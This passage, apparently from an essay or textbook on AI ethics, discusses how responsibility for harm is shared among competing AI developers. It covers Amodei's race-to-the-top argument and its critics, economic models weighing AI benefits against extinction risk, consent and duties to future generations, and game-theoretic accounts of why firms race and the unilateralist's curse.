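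The method also handles unequal companies. Suppose D's model is stronger, so that rushing its release yields 70 flaws a month. D's release now overwhelms the maintainers whenever it comes second or third, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders, so D's share of the harm is a half and the others have a sixth each. D's share is larger than the two fifths of the extra flaws it caused by rushing, because D needs only one partner to overwhelm the maintainers, while any of the others needs either D or both of the remaining two.

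A share of this kind is a poor guide to what a company should do. In the original case with three companies, the 20 deaths happen only if all three rush, so each company's share is a third, or about seven deaths. But any one of them could have saved all 20 people by waiting. A company that weighed only seven deaths against its profits would leave out 13 people whose lives also depended on its choice.

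Parfit calls counting by shares the first mistake in moral mathematics, and he illustrates it with another mine. Four rescuers can save a hundred miners, but only if all four come. One of them could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. Counting by shares, that rescuer would save only twenty-five people at the mine and so should leave, but then the miners die and fifty fewer people are saved overall. Shares are better suited to dividing compensation afterwards, and courts have their own rules for that.

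### Grounds for unequal shares

The quarters also leave out everything about the companies except their effect on the total. *The future of AI in our hands?* (Persson and Hedlund, 2021) borrows five principles for distributing responsibility from the debate about climate change: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. The paper covers forward-looking responsibility for steering AI, mainly how much of it falls on ordinary citizens and consumers, but most of its discussion can also be applied to rival companies.

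*Contribution* is the most familiar ground and the closest to what Persson and Hedlund call desert. In the climate debate it usually means that whoever caused the problem should fix it. Persson and Hedlund adapt it to future harm by counting the creation of risk, so a developer with a more dangerous model has a larger share of responsibility even before anyone is hurt. Once harm has occurred, Thompson holds that having caused it only makes someone a candidate for blame, and the degree of blame depends on what they knew and how freely they chose. Ignorance is no excuse if it was negligent. Executives who reward their staff for finishing fast should expect them to cut corners, even if they could not have predicted how. Officials who plead that they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options, like a sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. A developer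 close to bankruptcy has a better claim to that excuse than one with enough money to last for years.

*Capacity* covers money, knowledge, control and political influence. Nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do, so capacity limits every other ground for responsibility. It is also a ground in itself, because the way to get a task done is to give it to those who can do it. Persson and Hedlund answer the objection that this punishes competence by arguing that responsibility brings influence as well as burdens, and that capacity can change. A small developer that lacks the staff to estimate the combined effect of several releases may have a duty to hire them, and larger developers may have a duty to help.

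In Iris Marion Young's social connection model, a party's share of responsibility depends on its position and power. A company that contributed no more than its rivals can still bear more responsibility if customers and governments listen to it. Because of its position, a company that runs the database where researchers report new flaws might see the total before anyone else, even if it is the poorest of the four. The leader in a race also has a special position, because its rivals lose less by waiting when it waits too.

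The case for counting *benefit* is that a company should not keep the profits of a risk that patients bore. Benefit is weak evidence of fault, since security firms also earn more when hospitals come under attack and may have done nothing wrong. Benefit is more useful for deciding who pays for a common remedy. For example, the companies could have prevented every death by paying for enough extra maintainers to repair 160 flaws a month, and it would have been fair to ask the most from those that earned the most by releasing early.

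These grounds serve different purposes, so there is no need to choose only one. Blame should be based on contribution, adjusted for knowledge and freedom, while capacity and position are better for deciding who must act next. Several of the grounds will often point to the same company, because the company with the most powerful models also tends to have the most money and the most attention from governments.

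That creates a new difficulty, because Persson and Hedlund also argue that responsibility must come with matching influence. It makes no sense to tell people they are responsible for something they have no say in. They warn that giving the most responsibility to the most capable can therefore make power even more unequal. They would also give those most vulnerable to AI a say in how it develops, which in the hospital case means the patients.

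### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

A leading developer can accept a large share of responsibility and argue that the best way to meet it is to keep leading. This is a stronger argument than the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because the company claims to have reduced the harm. In a similar case from Parfit, one man tricks another into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A third man can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the third man should do it and that the poisoner is the real murderer. A careful AI company sees itself as the third man, making the best of a situation that others have created.

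Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the fullest recent version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has looked for a middle way by trying to show that a company can be careful and still succeed, so that AI companies start to compete on safety, in what he calls a race to the top.

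*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how a race to the top is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them. Responsible practices attract talented staff, so rivals have to match them. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. When new recruits come because of a good practice, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says explicitly that a race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

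He also admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In the hospital example, suppose that without company A there would be three developers, all rushing, and 120 flaws a month. A enters the market, does its full twelve weeks of safety work and adds only 10 flaws, which raises the total to 130. If its example persuades one rival to be equally careful, the total falls to 100 and the hospitals are safe. But if A's lead also spurs the remaining two to build stronger models sooner, so that each of their rushed releases yields 50 flaws, the total is 120 again. A must then persuade two rivals to bring the total below what it would have been without A.

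Nobody has measured these two effects for the real industry. Amodei says that Anthropic's record supports the strategy and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and the White House accord later that month recommended similar steps for the whole industry. One would expect that sequence if the race to the top works, although the accord may have had other causes.

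In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a leading company draws its rivals into a race for capability as well as a race for safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off, because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still push others to improve when it is not in the lead, though less strongly. If so, the race to the top is a reason to have a careful company near the frontier, but a much weaker reason to push the frontier forward.

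Amodei's argument also relies on forecasts from people with a stake in the answer. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Outsiders have good reason to want evidence from someone else, although a forecast from an interested party can still be correct, and the remark about accelerating the field hardly helps Anthropic's case.

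The claim about authoritarian powers most needs such evidence. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large and lasting it would be, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Companies also sometimes overstate what a threat from abroad justifies. It may be a reason for at least one American developer to stay ahead of China, but it does not explain why four of them must race one another.

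More than one company can use this argument. If the four developers differ in how careful they are, three of them can truthfully say that someone worse would take their place. The fourth will race anyway. So even if the three use the argument in good faith, the four companies can all end up racing, one more than it takes to overwhelm the maintainers. Amodei can fairly reply that he is defending the decision to build AI carefully and has never defended rushing, but this limits what the argument can justify. It can't justify cutting safety work to avoid losing to a careless rival, because a company that does so gives up the greater care that was its reason for being in the market.

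The comparison with the poisoned man breaks down for a related reason. The poisoner had already acted, so nothing the third man did could influence him, whereas developers respond to one another. If B is rushing partly because A is ahead, A helped create the danger it cites as its reason for continuing.

Even if a careful leader does reduce the harm, the other companies' patients are still at risk, and any two of the four companies could have protected them completely. Leading carefully is therefore no substitute for seeking a joint solution if other companies might agree to one. In both essays, Amodei argues for leading and also calls for companies and governments to coordinate on slowing down. The concern is with companies that argue only for leading.

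### Does sharing responsibility dilute it?

When several companies cause harm together, each can bear full blame for it rather than a share. Each of the two gunmen is fully a murderer. Parfit says that when exactly four rescuers are needed to save a hundred miners, each of them saves a hundred lives, "not by himself, but with the help of the others". The same goes for harm. Each of the three companies in the original case could have prevented all 20 deaths, and this is no less true of A because B and C could have prevented them too.

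People may still *feel* less responsible when they share the burden. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility: someone who sees an emergency may feel less need to help if others are there who could do it. It is uncertain how far this applies to companies. A bystander has seconds to decide and is often among strangers, while a developer has weeks, knows its rivals and employs people whose job is to look for danger. But responsibility may also diffuse within a company, if its safety team assumes that the lawyers will object to an early release, and beyond it, if the whole company assumes that a regulator or a rival will warn of the danger. Diffusion of responsibility could explain why nobody acted, but it would not excuse anyone.

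Thompson warns, "If everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it". He also thinks that blaming individuals separately will often fall short, because a large organisational failure can do more damage than their mistakes seem to add up to. So he proposes appointing specific people in advance to watch for faults in how an organisation works and get them corrected. If they fail, everyone will know whom to hold responsible, however many people were involved in the disaster. He concedes that it is ironic to solve the problem of many hands by adding more hands.

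For the four companies, that would mean giving somebody the job of adding up the flaws, with access to all four models and the authority to demand a delay. Thompson says that such overseers must be independent and must also know the organisation well. Such people are hard to find, because people usually learn how a company really works by spending years inside it, and the friendships they form there can make them less independent.

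## How should benefits be weighed against risks, and for which generations?

An overseer who can demand a delay needs to know when the benefits of delay outweigh the harms. In the hospital case, the decision is easy because the companies lose six weeks of sales and waiting may save 20 lives. Delaying more capable AI could also lead to deaths, because those systems might speed up the discovery of medicines and help poor countries grow richer. We have to weigh those lives against the lives of everyone who would die in a catastrophe, and perhaps of everyone who would then never be born.

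### The price of a year

Suppose AI companies delay deploying a very powerful system by a year, and 10 million people whom it would have saved die in the meantime. That is 0.125% of the world's population of about 8 billion, all of whom would die in an extinction. Counting only people alive now, the delay therefore saves more lives than it loses, on average, if the extra year of safety work cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points, say from 2% to below 1.875%.

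The 10 million is an invented figure, but the real one has an upper limit. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, which is about 62 million a year. Even a system that prevented all these deaths from the day it launched would raise the break-even point to only 0.78 percentage points.

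The break-even point also depends on whether we count lives or years of life. If the new medicines would give each of the 10 million another ten years, while the average person has 40 years left to lose, it falls to about 0.03 percentage points. If the medicines would give everyone who lived to see them several more centuries, someone who died during the delay would lose about as many years as someone who died in the catastrophe, and the break-even point would return to roughly 0.125 percentage points.

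Counting future people affects the balance of benefits and risks far more than any of this. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future.

| Whose lives count | Lives lost in extinction | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
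| People alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 800 |
| Also the next 100 billion people | 108 billion | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Also everyone in Bostrom's estimate | 10 million billion | About 1 in a billion |

Someone who valued each future life at a thousandth of a present one would still accept a year's delay to reduce the risk by one in a million.

Häggström is wary of calculations like the last one, because they multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. If we took them literally, we could be forbidden to cross the street, since any such act has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe. He also thinks the argument from future people is unnecessary, because a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone alive already amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

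All of these calculations assume that AI could cause extinction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a 2026 paper on arguments for that threat, points out that doubts about those arguments would make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. Häggström thinks the risk is well into double-digit percentages. He accepts that others will dispute this, but argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

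### Growth against extinction

Economists have tried to work out how much risk the benefits could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asks how long society should run a hypothetical AI that makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the normal American rate, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

Jones starts from the value that Americans place on their own lives. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to them and they consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10%. It also brings a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption, which is a loss of 6%. The gain is larger, so society should run the AI. But as people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and they should stop when it reaches ten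 years' consumption. In general, they should stop when

*value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk.*

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and society should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

How long it takes to reach the stopping point depends on how fast the value of extra income falls. Economists describe this with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. With a yearly risk of 1%, Jones finds that:

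- If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.
- If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance that everyone has died.
- If γ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, with a 2% chance.

In a second version of the model, society takes the whole risk on the day it adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for an AI that brings 10% growth and for one that makes everyone infinitely rich. He also considers what happens if the AI halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100.

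| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite income | Infinite income and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth is worth only a 7.1% risk, because well-being has an upper limit. On Jones's scale, a typical American is already at 6, and nobody can get above 7, however rich they become. Moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But incomes would grow by 2% a year without AI, which would eventually bring people close to the limit anyway. This halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

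The model puts no such limit on the value of longer lives. Jones describes them as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, because both change a person's chance of being alive next year. Halving the death rate is enough on its own to justify about a one-in-four risk of extinction. For anyone with a γ of 2 or more, the case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends almost entirely on its medical benefits.

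In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations makes society more cautious if AI brings only wealth. The acceptable risk for infinite income then falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to about 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

This result depends on assuming that society must accept the AI now or never. In the model, if society rejects the AI, the death rate never falls. If a safer AI could instead bring the same medicine 50 years later, later generations would lose almost nothing by the delay, and someone who cared about them would want to wait. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until further work can no longer lower the risk, and that calculations like his apply from then on.

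He also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. The two are alike for an individual but not for a society, because births can make up for ordinary deaths over time, whereas nobody is born after extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reflects part of this difference. The birth rate offsets the death rate in its formula for discounting the welfare of a whole population, but does not appear in its formula for an individual.

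Society can also spend money to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million value that American agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Even allowing for the possibility that the spending achieves little, Jones finds that in most of his scenarios it is worth spending at least 1% of national income every year to reduce the risk. This holds even if future generations are given no weight. The exceptions are mainly those where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

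Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion from a wider range of scenarios. They find that a planner acting for humanity would spend a great deal to reduce the risk, and might give up the most powerful AI if the risk could not be eliminated. The planner would accept the risk only if well-being could rise without limit, and would still spend heavily on safety.

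These models include little about what people would do with their longer and richer lives. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that a goal stated only in terms of consumption, total well-being or survival leaves much of a good life unspecified.

### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has twice considered how fast to develop technology, 23 years apart, and his conclusions look like opposites. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts everyone who could ever live. If people could one day settle our cluster of galaxies, every second of delay means that more than ten trillion possible people never exist. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. A utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of over 10 million years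 to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are alive now. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses human abilities, and Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. A launch with a risk *x* of killing everyone then lengthens the average life if

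(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If the gain were only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. In this selection from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a yearly reduction of 10% lowers a 20% risk to 18% after one year.

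| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk now: 5% | Risk now: 20% | Risk now: 50% | Risk now: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait before launch is short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. For example, suppose a launch has a 20% risk of failure and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting and so misses a launch with an 80% chance of success, a loss of about 2% of what is at stake. A year of research lowers the risk by about two percentage points, which nearly balances that loss, so the best wait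 is only eight months.

However, the model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, so that people have an average of 40 years left. That would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own daily figure. Most people's risk of dying is very low until old age. With the actual death rate in his formula, the best delay in the same case grows from eight months to about eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat lower because people would age during the delay, but still far more than eight months.

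Bostrom's practical suggestion is less extreme than his 97% figure. He favours developing the system quickly and then pausing before full deployment, in most cases for months or a few years, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less scrupulous developers.

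The two papers are more consistent than they look. In 2003 Bostrom had already written that someone who cares mainly about existing people must balance safety against speed, because those people need to live long enough to benefit. The papers differ in whose lives he counted. In a discussion below the online version, one reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom told a different reader that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one.

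Both his model and the break-even sum depend on how much a year of research improves safety, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) uses the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, to illustrate what could be at stake. On those judgements, humans have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI if development goes ahead at full speed. If a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, and finishes at most a year late, the chance falls to 8%, but its customers lose 13% of the value they would have had from its services over five years.

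Losing control would not necessarily lead to extinction, and the real effect of safety research may be much smaller. But even a hundredth of that reduction would be 0.67 percentage points, five times what is needed to justify a delay that leads to 10 million deaths.

### People who do not exist yet

A death is just as serious if it happens later. Suppose company A knowingly leaves a flaw in hospital software, and 30 years later attackers use it to kill a 20-year-old patient. The patient wasn't born when A made its decision, but that hardly excuses A. Governments accept some duty to people not yet born in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

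It is harder to say what we owe to people who exist only because of what we did. In a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom points out that any action with a large effect on the future also changes which people are conceived. If AI companies race and leave the world in a bad state, the people born into it cannot say that they would have been better off if the companies had waited, because other people would have been born instead. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. If an action can be wrong only when it makes a particular person worse off, the companies seem not to have wronged these people, provided their lives are still worth living.

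One reply is to compare the two futures instead of the people in them. A future in which people live long, healthy lives is better than one in which different people live short, sick ones, and that seems a good enough reason to prefer it. Another reply is that people can have a complaint without being worse off overall. The dying patient's family would not excuse A's careless release because the patient's parents would never have met without it. Their complaint is that A left a danger where it knew somebody would get hurt, and this complaint holds even if A did not know who that would be.

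These replies lead to different conclusions about extinction. If we compare futures, extinction is a terrible loss if we think it is good that happy people exist. If we rely on complaints, only the people killed by the catastrophe would have one. So someone can firmly believe that we must not leave later generations a ruined world, and still doubt that we must make sure later generations exist.

Some reasons to want a future do not depend on settling this question. Present people have children and grandchildren, and much of what they work for, from medical research to building a city, loses its point if everyone soon dies. They also inherited medicine, science and law from people who could expect nothing from them in return, and it seems fair to pass these on.

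Many decisions don't depend on how much weight future generations get. For a developer facing a 10% risk of killing everyone, safety work is worth paying for even if only existing people count. The weighting matters most when the risk is small or falls slowly. If the risk is 5% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's model for existing people favours launching at once, but anyone who gives much weight to future generations would want to wait.

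### Who agreed to the risk?

Averaging benefits and risks does not settle who may decide to take the risks. Häggström describes a taxi ride with two members of your family. A bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver, because nobody knows the probability of a disaster, billions of lives are at stake, and the company head, unlike the driver, does not ask the people at risk.

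Bostrom would say that this leaves out the best reason for hurrying. In his version of the story, the passengers would be on their way to hospital, and some would die before they arrived.

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before a dangerous treatment, but this rule is difficult to extend to technology. Häggström takes the problem from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every person on Earth had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead, but without that veto, some people will face risks they never accepted. Häggström therefore asks for democratic rather than individual consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom's 2026 paper, he says this should mean at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent".

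One reply is that delaying AI also imposes deaths on people without their consent. A woman with a cancer that AI could have cured in time never agreed to wait. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to risk people's lives without asking them has to explain why it is acceptable to let her die without asking her.

The cancer kills the woman and the company fails to save her, whereas in a catastrophe the company's own product kills people who would otherwise have lived. Most of us think it worse to kill than to fail to save, which is why a doctor may not test a dangerous drug on unwilling patients even if the results would save more people than the test killed. This distinction better supports a company that chooses to wait than a government that stops a company from offering a cure, because the government is actively keeping help from people who want it.

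The surgery comparison also has a weakness. A patient who chooses surgery risks only her own life, but launching superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of healthy people, and those willing to take that risk can't accept it on behalf of others. Bostrom himself shows that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch, while people who are young and comfortable have more to lose.

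A government that delays for a year can also change its decision the next year, but nobody can reverse extinction. Reversibility does not help the people who die during that year, and their deaths count against delay. But the woman's case does not give a company the right to decide for everyone. It shows that no available choice has everybody's consent, which makes a fair way of choosing more important.

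No such procedure exists for the whole world. Häggström would like elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but he says we have nothing of the kind now. When a reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that his analysis could inform the choice, whoever ought to make it. That is a reasonable defence of the analysis, but it does not support a company that cites the analysis as permission.

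Specialised AI might make the choice less stark. If it could find treatments for ageing without the dangers of superintelligence, fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom agrees that this would make a longer wait worthwhile.

### Why the duty to future people is shared

People alive now have some influence over AI companies because they can buy from a more careful company, vote for stricter laws or sue for compensation. Future people can do none of these things, so they give companies no financial reason to protect them.

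Present voters may care about their descendants' interests, but perhaps not enough. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

One careful company can't protect later generations on its own. If company A gives up a large part of its revenue to make its models safe and company B's model then causes extinction, later generations gain nothing from A's sacrifice. They need every developer to be careful, but they can't reward the careful ones or put pressure on the rest.

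Developers also need to add up their risks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, even though each company had stayed within the limit.

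Suppose instead that 2% is the limit for all releases together, and that four companies each plan ten. Each release could then carry a risk of only about 0.05%. As in the hospital case, a company cannot calculate this without knowing what the others plan. The companies could also divide the 2% unequally, for example by allowing more risk for a model that will do more good. But someone has to divide it, and future people cannot take part in that decision. The companies' duty to them therefore includes agreeing on how much total risk is acceptable, or accepting a limit that governments set for everyone.

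### Sharing the gains

A risk is easier to justify to people who will share in the benefits. The Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 aims for the field, include a "shared benefit principle" that AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible". In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, Conn (2018) asked several researchers about this principle. The psychologist Joshua Greene described it as a message to whoever first develops advanced AI, given before anyone knows who that will be: "It's not yours".

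The timing Greene mentions is useful because, while the race is still on, each company might lose and so has something to gain from a promise that the winner will share. Once one company has won, it has little reason to make that promise.

Others Conn interviewed saw difficulties. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, worried that people would benefit only as far as they could afford to, and wanted the principle to apply regardless of wealth. The philosopher Patrick Lin objected that benefiting as many people as possible could justify severe harm to a few. His objection is especially strong for AI risk, because a large total benefit does not show that the people exposed to the danger are treated fairly.

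A windfall clause would turn the principle into a commitment. In it, a company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. For example, it might promise a fifth of any yearly profit above $1 trillion. It would owe nothing below that threshold, which is higher than any company's yearly profit so far. If it made $1.5 trillion, it would owe $100 billion, or about $12 for every person in the world.

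The clause would work better if all the leading developers adopted it. A company that made the promise alone might find it harder to attract investors, who could put their money into a rival that keeps everything. If all of them paid into a common fund, none would be at a disadvantage. Winning would also be worth a little less to each, which might slightly reduce the pressure to race.

But profits are a poor measure of who gains from AI. If four companies compete fiercely, prices may fall so far that none reaches the profit threshold, and most of the benefit will go to customers, who may be mostly in rich countries. A company could also move its profits into a subsidiary that never made the promise. And money does not replace consent or safety. A $12 payment gives nobody a say in how much risk to take, and if the catastrophe happens, there will be no one left to pay.

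## Why do firms that want safety still race, and when could they hold back?

Developers could all accept the same limit on total risk and still exceed it together. A company may lose too much by waiting if its rivals rush, or it may honestly misjudge its own model. Racing may also leave all the companies better off than pacing would, so that only outsiders lose.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose only two companies, A and B, are near the frontier, and each can either wait for its safety work to finish or rush its release. In each cell, the first number is A's profit and the second is B's, in billions of dollars.

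| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A rushes** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If B waits, A earns 8 by rushing and 6 by waiting. If B rushes, A earns 2 by rushing and nothing by waiting. A does better by rushing whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both rush and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 6 each by waiting. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither company would gain by changing its choice alone.

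Trust can't help them. Suppose A becomes completely certain that B will wait. A then compares 6 with 8 and rushes.

Now suppose that a company that rushes alone earns only 5, perhaps because customers find out that it skipped tests its rival completed.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Both companies waiting is now an equilibrium, because A would earn less by rushing while B waits. Both rushing is still an equilibrium, because a company that waits alone earns nothing. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, A expects 6*p* from waiting and 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from rushing, so A should wait if *p* is more than two thirds.

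In this game, whether the companies hold back depends on how much they trust each other. If each is only 60% sure that the other will hold back, both will rush, and each will take the other's rushing as proof that it was right to do the same. A credible promise to hold back could have saved each company $4 billion. The same promise wouldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does better by rushing whatever the other does, so somebody has to change the payoffs.

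The difference also affects what a company can say in its defence. In an assurance game, "They would have rushed anyway" is a poor excuse if the company never tried to find out whether its rivals would wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, asking would have achieved little, and the company's duty is to support penalties or rules that would make waiting the better choice.

### What moves companies from one game to the other

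Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, set out the general condition. A company should cooperate if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it takes advantage of the other's cooperation and *d* if neither cooperates. This gives five factors that make cooperation more likely:

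- *High trust*: *p* is higher.
- *Shared upside*: *a* is higher, for example because customers pay more for safe products.
- *Low exposure*: *b* is less bad, so a company that waits alone loses little.
- *Low advantage*: *c* is lower, for example because a regulator fines the company that rushed.
- *Shared downside*: *d* is lower, for example because a joint rush ends in lawsuits against both.

In the assurance game above, moving any one of the four payoffs by one billion in the right direction lowers the trust A needs from two thirds to a half. The prisoner's dilemma is harder to change. It becomes an assurance game only if *a* exceeds *c*, which requires a larger shared upside or a smaller advantage.

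Making a joint race more frightening can even backfire. Suppose that in the first table both companies lose 1 billion if both rush. A would now wait if it expected B to rush, but would still rush if it expected B to wait. A is therefore more tempted to rush the more it trusts B to be careful. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that trust can reduce cooperation in such games. Warnings about the dangers of a race are therefore not enough if a company that races alone still wins.

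Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they do not usually release untested drugs to beat one another. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive to sell. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI because customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, many victims will be people who never bought it, and the worst harms could exceed anything a company could pay. But they accept that companies may gain less from being first than they think, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

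Companies also face the same choice again with each new model. If B rushes this time, A can refuse to wait next time, and losing that future cooperation makes rushing less worthwhile for B. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can therefore have payoffs more like those of an assurance game. But if progress is so fast that one lead could decide the race, the companies are close to playing a single round.

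### One mistaken company is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem that arises even if nobody is selfish. Suppose five companies each have a model that would do more harm than good if any of them released it, say because it would help amateurs make a dangerous virus. All five care only about the public, and they test carefully, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a release to be safe. The chance that at least one of them releases is

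1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

With ten companies it is 65%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released some rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same, and one person's misjudgment was enough to cause the damage.

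The formula assumes the companies make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release would stay at 10%. Real developers use overlapping methods, so the true chance is probably between 10% and the formula's result.

Independent judgements are very valuable if the companies pool them. If the five voted and released only with a majority in favour, at least three would have to be wrong for a harmful release to go ahead, and the probability of that is less than 1%. Requiring unanimity would make harmful releases rarer still, but it would also block more beneficial ones. If each company also had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a beneficial release, there would be a 41% chance that at least one blocked it. Bostrom and colleagues count such vetoes as another form of the curse.

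Without a vote, companies can still each set a higher standard for release. Each should ask what it would believe if it knew that all the others had decided against release, because its own decision matters only in that case. The more companies there are, the stronger the evidence each should require before releasing.

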